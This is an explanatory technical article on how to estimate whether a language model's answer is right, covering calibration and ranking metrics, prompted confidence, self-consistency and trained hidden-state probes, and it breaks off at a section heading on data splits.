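# Estimating how likely a language model's answer is to be right: trained probes and prompted confidence

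## What a confidence estimate is and how it is scored

A confidence estimate is a number, usually between 0 and 1, that expresses how likely a language model's answer is to be right. Language models can write a wrong answer as fluently as a right one, so readers need more than the wording to decide which answers to accept. There are three main ways to get an estimate. A user can ask the model how sure it is. Software can read the probabilities the model computed while writing. A developer with access to the model's internals can train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from them whether the answer is correct. The same score, such as 0.9, may mean quite different things depending on which method produced it.

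### How a model produces an answer

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. To produce the next token, it passes the text so far through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a vector of numbers for every token, called the hidden state, which the next layer transforms. In Qwen3-14B, an open model with 40 layers, each hidden state contains 5,120 numbers (Xi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*).

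From the final hidden state the model computes one raw score, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k/T)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp(z_j/T)}$$

The temperature $T$ sets how strongly probability is concentrated on the top token. A temperature near zero puts all the probability on one option, and a very high one spreads it evenly, according to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023). Three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0 get probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at $T=1$, and 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 at $T=0.5$. The software picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Because the pick is usually random, the same question can get a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next.

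These probabilities measure how likely the text is, and only indirectly whether what it asserts is true. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, give the example of "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president", which are the same answer but have different token probabilities. The probabilities also depend on how words are split into tokens. In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that all five models they tested predicted the later tokens of a word with more certainty than the first. This is probably because the first token has already settled which word is coming.

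Anyone who downloads a model's open weights can save its hidden state at any layer and token, and a company can do the same with its own closed model. Users of a text-only service get only the answer. Some services also return token probabilities, but not hidden states. In *Factual Confidence of LLMs*, Mahaut, Aina and colleagues (2024) sorted confidence methods into five groups and found that only trained probes need the model's weights or labelled training data. Asking the model how confident it is, or sampling it repeatedly and checking whether the answers agree, works with text alone.

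### Three things a score may predict

Studies use "confidence" for predictions about three different things, and a good result on one need not carry over to the others.

A confidence estimate can be about whether a given statement is true. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trains probes on the hidden state at the last token of sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France". Mahaut and colleagues made false statements, such as "Victor Hugo was born in China", by swapping one item in a true statement, and tested on equal numbers of true and false statements. The model under study wrote none of these sentences. Kadavath and colleagues observed that models tend to rate their own samples as plausible, so a model's own errors are likely to be harder to catch.

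A probe can also be trained to predict whether the model's own answer is correct. The label then depends on the particular model and answer, so researchers must first generate answers and grade them. They must also keep the probe from relying on incidental features, such as answer length. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) does this by appending the word "True" or "False" to each generated answer and training the probe to predict whether the appended word fits. Right and wrong answers appear equally often under both labels, so length or style alone predicts the label no better than chance.

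The remaining target is whether the model will correctly answer a question it has not yet answered. *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) predicts this from the hidden state at the last token of the question, before the model has generated anything. Kadavath and colleagues call this quantity P(IK), for "I know", and define its true value as the fraction of the model's sampled answers that are correct. They distinguish P(IK), which concerns a fact about the model, from P(True), the probability a model gives to its own proposed answer being correct, which concerns a fact about the world. They also warn that a P(IK) classifier may simply learn how hard a question is in general. Usage of these names varies, and Mahaut and colleagues apply P(True) to any statement in the input, whoever wrote it.

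Even a probe trained on correctness labels may track the model's own judgement of its answer rather than whether the answer is right. In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, Lu (2026) graded answers from four models and then asked each model whether its answer was correct. The grade and the model's judgement usually agree, so ordinary data cannot show which of them a probe follows. When Lu isolated the cases where they conflict, probes built from the contrast between right and wrong answers often scored wrong answers that the model had judged correct above right answers that it had judged wrong. The test covers only confident judgements on questions the model sometimes gets right and sometimes wrong, so it does not show how often such conflicts arise in ordinary use. Still, a probe and a prompt may partly measure the same self-assessment, which matters when comparing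 them.

The raw number may not be on a probability scale, whatever the target. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) derives both P(True) and P(IK) from the probabilities of two option letters, and treats neither as a probability of being correct until it has been recalibrated on labelled items.

### Calibration, ranking and the Brier score

Take $n$ answers. Answer $i$ has confidence $p_i$, and $y_i$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A score is perfectly calibrated if, for every value $c$,

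$$\Pr(y = 1 \mid p = c) = c$$

Of 100 answers scored 0.8, 80 should be right. No finite test set can check this at every value of $c$, so Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, sort answers into bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$ by confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with its accuracy. Expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap, weighted by bin size:

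$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

The ideal score is zero, but an average over all bins can hide serious errors among the most confident answers. For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues also describe the maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap between confidence and accuracy in any single bin.

ECE depends on the choice of bins. Some studies use bins of equal width, while Kadavath and colleagues put equal numbers of predictions in each bin. The number of bins can also change how two methods compare. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) tested stated confidence and a probe on 842 questions. With fifteen bins, ECE was 0.037 for stated confidence and 0.050 for the probe. With ten bins, the figures were 0.033 and 0.034.

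Discrimination is a separate property: how well the score ranks right answers above wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. If $p^+$ is the score of a randomly chosen right answer and $p^-$ that of a randomly chosen wrong one,

$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(p^+ > p^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(p^+ = p^-)$$

An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. Only the order of the scores counts, so halving every confidence leaves AUROC unchanged. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) prefers AUROC for this reason, since the confidences that models state are often on the wrong scale. For the same reason, a high AUROC does not guarantee that answers scored 0.9 are right nine times in ten.

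The Brier score responds to both properties. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, and lower is better:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

If an answer's real chance of being right is $q$, the expected penalty for a confidence of $p$ is $(p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$, which is smallest at $p = q$. Exaggeration and false modesty both cost something. When all answers in a bin share one score, the total splits into three parts:

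$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_m \tfrac{|B_m|}{n}(\text{conf}_m - \text{acc}_m)^2}_{\text{reliability}} - \underbrace{\sum_m \tfrac{|B_m|}{n}(\text{acc}_m - \bar{y})^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \bar{y}(1-\bar{y})$$

Here $\bar{y}$ is the base rate, the model's overall accuracy. Reliability is similar to ECE but squares the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin instead of taking its absolute value. Resolution measures how much accuracy differs between bins, which makes a score useful for sorting answers. The last term depends only on the questions and the model, and it equals the Brier score from giving every answer a confidence equal to the base rate.

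### Ten answers, scored three ways

Suppose a model gives ten answers and six are right. Score A assigns 0.9 to five answers and 0.6 to the other five, and three answers in each group are right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.3 in the upper group and zero in the lower one, so ECE is $0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.15$. For AUROC, there are $6 \times 4 = 24$ pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The right answer scores higher in 6 pairs, lower in 6 and the same in 12. Each tie counts as half, so AUROC is $(6 + 6)/24 = 0.5$. The squared errors sum to 2.85, so the Brier score is $2.85/10 = 0.285$.

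Score B assigns 0.6 to all ten. Score C assigns 0.2 to every right answer and 0.1 to every wrong one.

| Score | ECE | AUROC | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 0.9 and 0.6, three of five right in each group | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.285 |
| B: 0.6 for every answer | 0 | 0.5 | 0.24 |
| C: 0.2 if right, 0.1 if wrong | 0.52 | 1 | 0.388 |

Score B is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which answers to check. Score C has the worst ECE and the worst Brier score, yet it separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly, and recalibration can fix its values. Platt scaling, which fits a logistic curve, $\sigma(as + b)$, to a score $s$ on labelled answers, would push C's two values towards 1 and 0 without changing their order. Recalibrating A could at best turn it into B, because both of A's groups are 60% accurate.

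Both patterns appear in real measurements. Ghosh and colleagues compared recalibrated stated confidence with agreement among ten sampled answers, on the 842 questions already mentioned. With ten bins, stated confidence had the lower ECE, 0.033 against 0.068, largely because its values clustered near the base rate of 28%. Agreement had twice the resolution and the better Brier score, 0.147 against 0.171, so ranking the two by ECE alone would have put the less informative signal first.

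*Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) reports the opposite case, in which a model called Microsoft-Decision-1 ranked its answers well, with an AUROC of 0.811, but was so overconfident that its ECE was 0.331. Xi and colleagues found something similar when they trained a probe on trivia questions, where Qwen3-14B is right about 73% of the time, and applied it unchanged to mathematics problems, where the model is right 94% of the time. The probe's AUROC was 0.864 and its ECE was 0.398. The model's stated confidence on the same answers had an ECE of only 0.045, with an AUROC of 0.638 and a Brier score of 0.052. A constant confidence of 0.944 would have a nearly identical Brier score of 0.053, so a Brier score or an ECE means little without the base rate.

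### Easy questions and right answers

AUROC can differ depending on whether answers are pooled across questions or compared within each question. Zhou and colleagues illustrate this with two questions, each answered ten times. The model gets nine answers right on the first question, and all ten receive a confidence score of 1. It gets one right on the second, and all ten receive a score of 0. Pooling the twenty answers gives an AUROC of 0.9. Within each question the scores are all tied, so AUROC is 0.5 and the score doesn't help in choosing among the answers.

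Overall AUROC pools answers to all questions, so a score can do well by separating easy questions from hard ones. Within-question AUROC compares right and wrong answers to the same question, which holds difficulty constant. It requires several sampled answers per question and excludes questions whose sampled answers are all right or all wrong. A score computed from the question alone, such as P(IK), is the same for every answer to that question, so its within-question AUROC is exactly 0.5, whatever its overall AUROC.

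The gap is large in practice. On the trivia questions, Xi and colleagues' probe had an AUROC of 0.948 overall but 0.743 within questions, measured on the 266 of 1,000 questions that had both right and wrong answers. When they used the probe to pick the best of 32 sampled answers, it picked a right one for 77.8% of questions, compared with 77.1% for a majority vote. At least one of the 32 answers was right for 87.9% of questions. Zhou and colleagues, who used token probabilities, also found that every model and metric they tried was better at distinguishing between questions than between answers to the same question.

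The within-question test can also show that a probe detects more than difficulty. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, trained a probe on the first 48 tokens of a small model's reasoning about logic puzzles. On a second set of puzzles, token probabilities and simple features of the question predicted success about as well as the hidden states did, so the probe might have been detecting only difficulty. But when given a right and a wrong answer to the same puzzle, the probe scored the right one higher 74% of the time. Difficulty cannot explain this result, though it is based on only 73 pairs.

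The kind of discrimination needed depends on the decision. Choosing among several answers to one question requires within-question discrimination, but a score that only reflects how hard each question is can still work well for deciding which questions to send to a human reviewer.

### Accepting answers above a threshold

Sending some answers to review and accepting the rest means setting a threshold $\tau$ and accepting every answer with $p_i \ge \tau$. Two quantities describe the outcome, both from Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*. Coverage is the share of answers accepted, and selective risk is the error rate among them:

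$$\text{coverage}(\tau) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[p_i \ge \tau], \qquad \text{risk}(\tau) = \frac{\sum_i (1-y_i)\,\mathbf{1}[p_i \ge \tau]}{\sum_i \mathbf{1}[p_i \ge \tau]}$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Some papers, such as *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026), instead threshold an uncertainty score and accept an answer when the score is low; the definitions are otherwise the same. For score A above, a threshold of 0.9 gives 50% coverage and 40% selective risk. Accepting all ten answers gives the same 40% error rate, so the threshold discards half of them without lowering the risk.

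*Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) tested GPT-6 Luna Decisions, a model that assigns a probability to the option it selects. The model gave a probability of at least 0.90 to 979 of its 1,271 answers (77% coverage), and 26 of those 979 were wrong (2.66% selective risk). Two other models in the comparison, Mercury Decide and Clef, had identical AUROCs of 0.865, but their selective risks at the same threshold were 7.39% and 3.37%. Mercury Decide also had higher coverage, 82% against 65%, so part of the difference in risk may reflect coverage and not how well each model ranked its answers.

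Comparing estimators at equal coverage removes this complication. Moving $\tau$ from 0 to 1 traces a risk-coverage curve, which *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) summarises by the area under it and by the risk at 80% and 90% coverage. The curve shows only the error rate on the test set. Guaranteeing a limit on future errors takes a further statistical step, and Geifman and El-Yaniv also gave a procedure for that.

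## Getting a confidence estimate by prompting the model

A user can ask a model for a percentage confidence in its answer, for several candidate answers with a probability for each, or for a verdict on whether a proposed answer is true. Self-consistency instead asks the original question several times. All of these methods need extra output or extra calls, so it makes sense to start with a score that the model computes anyway.

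### Token log-probability, the free reference

As a model writes an answer of $L$ tokens, it gives each chosen token a probability $p_t$. The usual score averages the logarithms of these probabilities:

$$s_{\text{token}} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L}\log p_t\right)$$

This is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. Dividing by $L$ stops long answers from scoring low merely because they are long. For example, if an answer's three tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, its joint probability is 0.36 and its score is 0.71.

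In multiple-choice questions, the option letter is a single token, so the model's probability for that letter can be used as the confidence score. Kadavath and colleagues found that their largest models gave well-calibrated probabilities when the prompt listed the options with letters. Further training on human preferences (reinforcement learning from human feedback) made the calibration worse, but adjusting the probabilities with a single temperature of 2.5 largely restored it on three tests.

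For free-text answers, the score depends on wording as well as truth, as noted above. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu et al., 2023) gives the example "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows", a false sentence in which every word fits the words before it.

This score also requires access to the model's probabilities. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, could compute it for the open model Llama 3 8B but not for GPT-5 mini or Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which they reached through commercial services. Where the probabilities are available, a prompted score should at least beat them, but it doesn't always. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) tested the small open model Gemma 3 4B on trivia. The entropy of the first output token, which measures how widely the model spread its probability over alternatives, had an AUROC of 0.701, compared with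 0.554 for the model's stated confidence.

### Asking for a percentage

The simplest request adds one instruction to the question:

> What is the capital of Australia? Give a short answer, then a whole number from 0 to 100 for how likely the answer is to be right.

The score is the number the model gives, divided by 100. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) introduced the idea in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, but they expected models to need training for it. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 10,000 of its own answers to addition and subtraction problems, each labelled with GPT-3's accuracy on that type of problem, and then tested it on other kinds of arithmetic. On questions with several right answers, such as naming a prime below 208, its stated confidence had a Brier score of 0.220 (lower is better), compared with 0.374 for token probability and 0.341 for a constant. On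 multiplication and division, its stated confidence scored 0.155, which was no better than the constant (0.153) and worse than token probability (0.104).

A year later, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues found in *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) that chat models could state usable probabilities without such training. On 1,000 trivia questions, ChatGPT's stated probability had an ECE of 0.068, compared with 0.140 for the share of ten samples that gave the most common answer. For GPT-4, the figures were 0.024 and 0.078. The improvement was less consistent for the open model Llama 2 70B.

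Xiong and colleagues found less favourable results when they measured how well stated confidence separated correct answers from incorrect ones, mostly on reasoning tasks. Across eight datasets, GPT-4's stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.627 and GPT-3's had 0.513, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance. Most of the stated values were multiples of five between 80% and 100%.

Newer models do better, at least on trivia. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.937 for Claude Sonnet 5 and 0.956 for DeepSeek Flash. These figures are rough because they come from only 99 questions, and the models made just eight and nine errors, respectively.

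### Asking for several candidate answers

Overconfidence in people tends to fall when they consider alternatives, which led Tian and colleagues to ask for more than one guess:

> Name the four most plausible answers and put a probability between 0 and 1 on each.

When the model gives several guesses with a probability for each, the most probable guess is taken as its answer and that probability as its confidence score. On science exam questions, ChatGPT's expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.234 with one guess to 0.132 with two and 0.065 with four. The scores' ability to rank right answers above wrong ones hardly changed, with an area under the curve of accuracy against coverage of 0.744, 0.766 and 0.763, respectively.

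The extra guesses therefore mainly lowered inflated confidence estimates, which a fitted correction can also do. Temperature scaling, which fits one parameter, reduced the ECE of the single guess to 0.084. Asking for alternatives is most useful when there are no labelled answers for fitting a correction.

### P(True)

Kadavath and colleagues proposed generating an answer first and then presenting it back to the model as a true-or-false question:

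> Question: Which city is the capital of Australia?
> Proposed answer: Canberra
> Is the proposed answer:
> (A) True
> (B) False
> The proposed answer is:

The software doesn't need the model's written reply. It reads the logits $z_A$ and $z_B$ of the two option tokens and normalises over them:

$$P(\text{True}) = \frac{e^{z_A}}{e^{z_A}+e^{z_B}} = \sigma(z_A - z_B)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Logits of 3 and 1 give $\sigma(2) = 0.88$. Unlike a stated percentage, the result can take any value between 0 and 1, so ties are rare.

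Kadavath and colleagues found that P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 0.5 when the prompt contained no worked examples. Adding examples mainly improved calibration and helped less with ranking. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them improved the scores on short-answer tasks, but helped less on code and written-out mathematics.

When a service hides token probabilities, one can estimate P(True) by sampling repeatedly and taking the share of replies that choose "True". Tian and colleagues did this for ChatGPT and got an expected calibration error of 0.164 on trivia, worse than the 0.068 for the model's stated probability. Meyer and colleagues instead made a second call that asked the model to give a number for a fixed answer. They call this P(True), but it is a stated confidence and has the same weaknesses.

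### Self-consistency

Self-consistency needs no question about confidence. The software samples $M$ further answers $\hat{y}_1, \dots, \hat{y}_M$ to the same question at a temperature above zero, and scores the original answer $\tilde{y}$ by the share that match it:

$$s_{\text{agree}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_i = \tilde{y}]$$

Studies differ in how they decide what counts as a match. Meyer and colleagues compared normalised text against a list of accepted variants, and Tian and colleagues had a language model judge whether two answers meant the same thing. Mahaut and colleagues used a model trained to detect whether one text implies another, and averaged its scores over all pairs among ten samples.

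If each sample also comes with a stated confidence $c_i$, the two signals can be combined. Xiong and colleagues weight each vote by its confidence:

$$s_{\text{avg}} = \frac{\sum_i \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_i=\tilde{y}]\,c_i}{\sum_i c_i}$$

Suppose the original answer is Canberra. Of five further samples, three give Canberra, with confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, and two give Sydney, with confidences of 0.9 and 0.6. Plain agreement is $3/5 = 0.6$, and weighting each sample by its confidence gives $2.6/4.1 = 0.63$. On GPT-4, weighting improved AUROC on five of six datasets but cut it from 0.844 to 0.410 on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, so average AUROC was the same with and without weighting.

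Agreement among sampled answers often separates right answers from wrong ones better than a single stated confidence does, especially in arithmetic. With GPT-3.5 on GSM8K, Xiong and colleagues raised AUROC from 0.548 to 0.927 by using agreement among five samples instead of one stated confidence. On professional law questions, AUROC rose only from 0.522 to 0.656.

Agreement between repeated samples can't reveal an error that the model makes every time. In Meyer and colleagues' test, all three extra samples repeated the wrong answer for four of DeepSeek Flash's nine errors and two of Claude Sonnet 5's eight. Agreement had AUROCs of 0.765 and 0.790, well below those of stated confidence on the same questions, and averaging the two signals gave no reliable gain. Three samples also allow only four possible scores, which creates many ties.

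Some reported figures for self-consistency are not comparable with these. Cacioli's Gemma study reports an AUROC of 0.999 with ten samples, but its confidence score is the number of samples that match the answer key, which nobody has in actual use.

### Averaging over paraphrases

A score can change with the wording of the prompt, so one remedy is to ask in $K$ different ways and take the mean, $\bar{c} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k c_k$. The rewording can apply to the confidence request, with the answer held fixed, or to the question itself. Mahaut and colleagues had a language model rewrite each input ten times, then discarded repeats and versions whose meaning had changed, which left about eight. Rewording the question may also change the answer, and then only the scores attached to matching answers should count in an answer's favour, as in the weighted formula above.

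SteerConf collects several answers, each with a stated confidence, by using prompts that steer the model's confidence. *DirEAG* (2026) builds on this technique to pool stated confidences in mathematics. Paraphrasing the question is not clearly better than resampling with the same prompt. Over five datasets, Xiong and colleagues got an average AUROC of 0.692 from agreement across paraphrases and 0.730 from agreement across repeats of one prompt.

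Averaging the model's stated confidence across several versions of a prompt cancels variation specific to one wording, but it does not correct overconfidence that all the versions share. If the model replies 95 to every version, the average is also 95.

### When to ask, and on what scale

Asking for the answer and the confidence together saves a call. It also improved calibration when ChatGPT gave a single guess. On trivia, Tian and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.068 when they asked for both together and 0.131 when they asked for the confidence in a follow-up. With two guesses, the results were nearly equal (0.050 and 0.047). Meyer and colleagues found that confidence scores requested together with the answer ranked answers better for DeepSeek Flash but worse for Claude Sonnet 5, so both methods need testing on the model in question.

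Asking for confidence in a follow-up prompt works on an existing answer and cannot change it. Xiong and colleagues instead put the question and answer into a fresh session, which gave the most consistent improvement of the prompts they tested on GPT-4. Asking for the answer and confidence together usually does little harm to the answer. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the same accuracy with and without the confidence request.

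In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Cacioli (2026) asked models to choose their confidence from ten verbal categories instead of giving a percentage, and accuracy in five of the seven models fell to between 0.2% and 4.2%. The prompt referred to "the answer above" before the model had given one, which may have led the models to skip the question.

Studies have found mixed effects on calibration when models reason before stating a confidence. Tian and colleagues found that having chat models explain their steps first did not improve calibration. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) later found better calibration in models trained to reason at length, and attributes it to behaviour such as checking an answer and exploring alternatives, during which the model revises its confidence. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) found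 that larger reasoning budgets can make models overconfident. These last two results are compatible because the first study compares different kinds of model, while the second varies how much reasoning the model is prompted to do. A calibration correction fitted at one reasoning setting may not work at another.

The numeric scale matters too. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, tested scales of different lengths on six large models and converted each reply $c$ on a scale from $l$ to $u$ into $(c-l)/(u-l)$. Every model's confidence separated right from wrong answers better on a 0–20 scale than on 0–100, after adjustment for task difficulty. On their measure, where 1 is ideal, GPT-5.2 rose from 0.92 to 0.95 and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 0.74 to 0.79. A 0–5 scale was too coarse and did worst. Raising the lower bound to 60 didn't spread the replies out, because the models still gave values near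 the top.

A model can express its confidence in phrases such as "almost certain" instead of numbers, but each phrase must then be converted to a probability. Tian and colleagues first based the conversion on a survey of 123 people, then on how often held-out answers with each phrase were correct. Switching to the second method cut ChatGPT's expected calibration error (ECE) on science questions from 0.166 to 0.064.

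### Replies without a usable score

Software has to extract the number from the reply, and sometimes it can't. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) used pattern matching for short replies and a second language model for replies that contained reasoning. A fixed output format and a range check help, because a bare "1" could mean 1% on one scale and certainty on another.

Dropping replies that the software can't parse can bias the results. In Cacioli's seven-model study, the software failed to parse 18.8% of replies with correct answers and 10.1% of those with incorrect ones. If a model is right 65% of the time, discarding replies at those rates lowers its measured accuracy to about 63%. Results should include the parse rate. When a deployed system gets an answer without a score, it can make a second request or send the answer to human review, but it should not silently assign a default value.

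When a model replied "I don't know", Zong and colleagues asked it again for its best guess and its confidence in that guess, so that every question had an answer to grade and a confidence score to test.

### Scores bunched near the maximum

The most common failure is that the model gives nearly every answer the same high confidence score. Cacioli gave 524 trivia questions to seven instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters and asked for a percentage confidence after each answer. On average, 91.7% of a model's scores were 95 or higher, and this share ranged from 72.4% to 96.8% across models. Two models never gave a score below 50. AUROC, which measures how well the scores rank right answers above wrong ones, was between 0.527 and 0.683, where 0.5 is chance. Most of this ability to rank answers came from the small share of scores below 95.

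The study used one short prompt and always took the most probable token, so its results reflect these models' default behaviour, not the best they can do. Larger models also give mostly the same few scores. Dai and Wang found that the three most frequent values made up 78% to 92% of replies on the 0–100 scale, and that each model used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible values. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of 100 on 68.4% of questions and was right on 79% of those.

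A model's high stated confidence may not match its own choices. Ghosh and colleagues collected 15,000 confidence percentages from Qwen2.5 models, of which 13,121 were 90 or higher. In a separate prompt, they offered the models one point for a right answer, minus two for a wrong one and zero for passing. An answer with probability $p$ of being right then scores $p - 2(1-p) = 3p - 2$ points on average, so answering is better than passing whenever $p$ exceeds two-thirds. The models still passed on 26.8% of the questions for which they had stated at least 90% confidence.

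### Sensitivity to wording

The same comparison shows how much the form of the request matters. Ghosh and colleagues asked for confidence as a percentage, as one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and through the answer-or-pass choice. If all three measured the same quantity, they would rank the questions similarly. The rank correlations were 0.126 between percentage and label, −0.069 between percentage and choice, and 0.247 between label and choice, far below the 0.60 threshold the team had set in advance. They were low partly because many questions received the same score, which left few differences in rank to compare. The one base model in the study used almost only two of the five labels, so the team excluded its stated confidence altogether.

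These models had at most 7 billion parameters, and larger ones give steadier scores. Meyer and colleagues kept each answer the same and reworded the request for a confidence score, once by paraphrasing it and once by asking for the chance that the answer was wrong. Scores changed by 0.043 to 0.084 on average, which moved 4% to 9% of answers across a threshold of 0.8.

Irrelevant text can also change a model's stated confidence. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* reports that adding short remarks conveying the user's attitude, such as criticism or approval, to prompts consistently raised stated confidence in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Telling the models to match their stated confidence to their internal probabilities had no significant effect. A later section compares the two measures.

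### What recalibration can repair

Platt scaling can correct stated scores that are on the wrong scale. For a stated score $p$, the fit usually follows a logit transform:

$$p' = \sigma\left(a\log\frac{p}{1-p} + b\right)$$

Temperature scaling is the special case $b = 0$ and $a = 1/T$. Scores of exactly 0 or 1 have infinite logits, so they need to be trimmed first, for example to 0.01 and 0.99. Tian and colleagues fitted the temperature on a fifth of their data and found it fairly stable whichever fifth they used.

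The intercept $b$ matters when a model is badly overconfident, because it lets Platt scaling lower a confidence of 0.9 to below 0.5. Temperature scaling leaves 0.5 unchanged, so it can only pull 0.9 down towards 0.5.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions. It states 95% confidence on 900 of them and is right on 630, and it states 60% on the other 100 and is right on 40. The ECE is $0.9 \times 0.25 + 0.1 \times 0.20 = 0.245$. Platt scaling with $a \approx 0.49$ and $b \approx -0.61$ maps the two scores to 0.70 and 0.40, which reduces the ECE to zero but leaves the AUROC at 0.56.

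Any strictly increasing map leaves AUROC and the risk-coverage curve unchanged, because both depend only on the order of the scores. Such a map also cannot separate the 630 right answers from the 270 wrong ones that share a score of 95%. As Cacioli writes, "No post-hoc rescaling can recover what was never emitted." After recalibration, a user who requires 90% confidence would accept none of these 900 answers, which is safer than accepting them all with a 30% error rate but leaves every one for review. Similarly, recalibrated stated confidence never rose above 0.50 in nine of the ten combinations of model and dataset that Ghosh and colleagues compared.

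Fitting a recalibration curve also requires accurate correctness labels. Meyer and colleagues checked DeepSeek Flash's 14 apparent errors by hand and found that four were right answers and one involved a disputed question. A confident right answer marked wrong looks like overconfidence, and the curve would lower the model's confidence to correct for it.

The stated number can carry new information only if the model is changed or another signal is added. Cacioli fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B to state the share of ten sampled answers that were correct, which raised AUROC from 0.554 to 0.774. The model then used almost only two values, 5% and 95%, and its accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.7%. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, used reinforcement learning with a reward of $2p - p^2$ for a right answer and $-p^2$ for a wrong one, where $p$ is the stated confidence.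 If the chance of being right is $q$, the expected reward is $2pq - p^2$, which is highest at $p = q$. ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049, and accuracy rose slightly. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce numbers that the model sometimes produces, so it can also be hindered when stated scores bunch around a few values. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) therefore proposes supervised fine-tuning to reshape the distribution of stated scores before reinforcement learning.

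## Training a probe to estimate confidence

Building a probe takes eight steps, none of which changes the model itself:

1. Have the model answer a large set of questions like those it will face in use.
2. Grade each answer as right or wrong.
3. Divide the questions into training, validation, calibration and test sets.
4. Save the hidden states behind each answer.
5. On the training set, fit a logistic regression for each combination of token position, layer and penalty strength under consideration.
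6. Keep the combination that does best on the validation set.
7. Recalibrate its scores on the calibration set.
8. Measure calibration and ranking on the test set.

### Collecting and grading answers

The training answers should come from the model under study, with the same prompt and sampling temperature as in use, because both affect the hidden states. When Xi and colleagues raised the temperature from 0.6 to 1.5 and repeated their search, the best layer stayed the same for Qwen3-14B but moved from layer 20 to 24 for Ministral-3-8B.

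Software can easily grade multiple-choice answers by comparing option letters, but numerical answers need rules about rounding and units. In *Confidently Wrong*, Wang (2026) trained probes on questions about company filings and accepted an answer if it was within 2% of the reference, including after correcting for a factor of 100 or 1,000. This correction allowed for answers in percent instead of decimals, or in thousands instead of millions. A wrong sign always counted as an error. A language model that regraded 120 of the answers agreed with 90% of the "right" labels and 93% of the "wrong" ones. Wang estimates that 4% to 6% of the labels are incorrect.

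Free-text answers usually have to be graded by a language model, because exact matching rejects correct answers that use an alias or are more specific than the reference answer. Xi and colleagues used Qwen3-32B and compared 200 of its grades with string matching. The two methods differed on 19 answers, and a manual review found that the language model was right on 18 of them. On the other, it had treated two different South African stadiums as the same place.

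Label errors matter most for high scores. Suppose a grader flips 5% of labels at random in both directions. An answer with a 98% chance of being right then gets a "right" label with probability

$$0.98 \times 0.95 + 0.02 \times 0.05 = 0.932$$

A probe that fitted these labels perfectly would score the answer 0.93 and could not score any answer above 0.95. Anyone who plans to accept only answers scored above 0.95 therefore needs cleaner labels.

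Labeling answers as right or wrong also requires a rule for refusals. Xi and colleagues count "I don't know" as a wrong answer, which is reasonable for measuring accuracy but adds errors that are easy to detect. Among answers that Qwen3-8B repeated in all eight of Wang's resamples, the probe separated refusals from right answers with an AUROC of 0.98, but separated calculation errors from right answers with an AUROC of only 0.73. A test set with many refusals can therefore make a probe look better at catching wrong answers than it is.

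### Keeping related answers in one split

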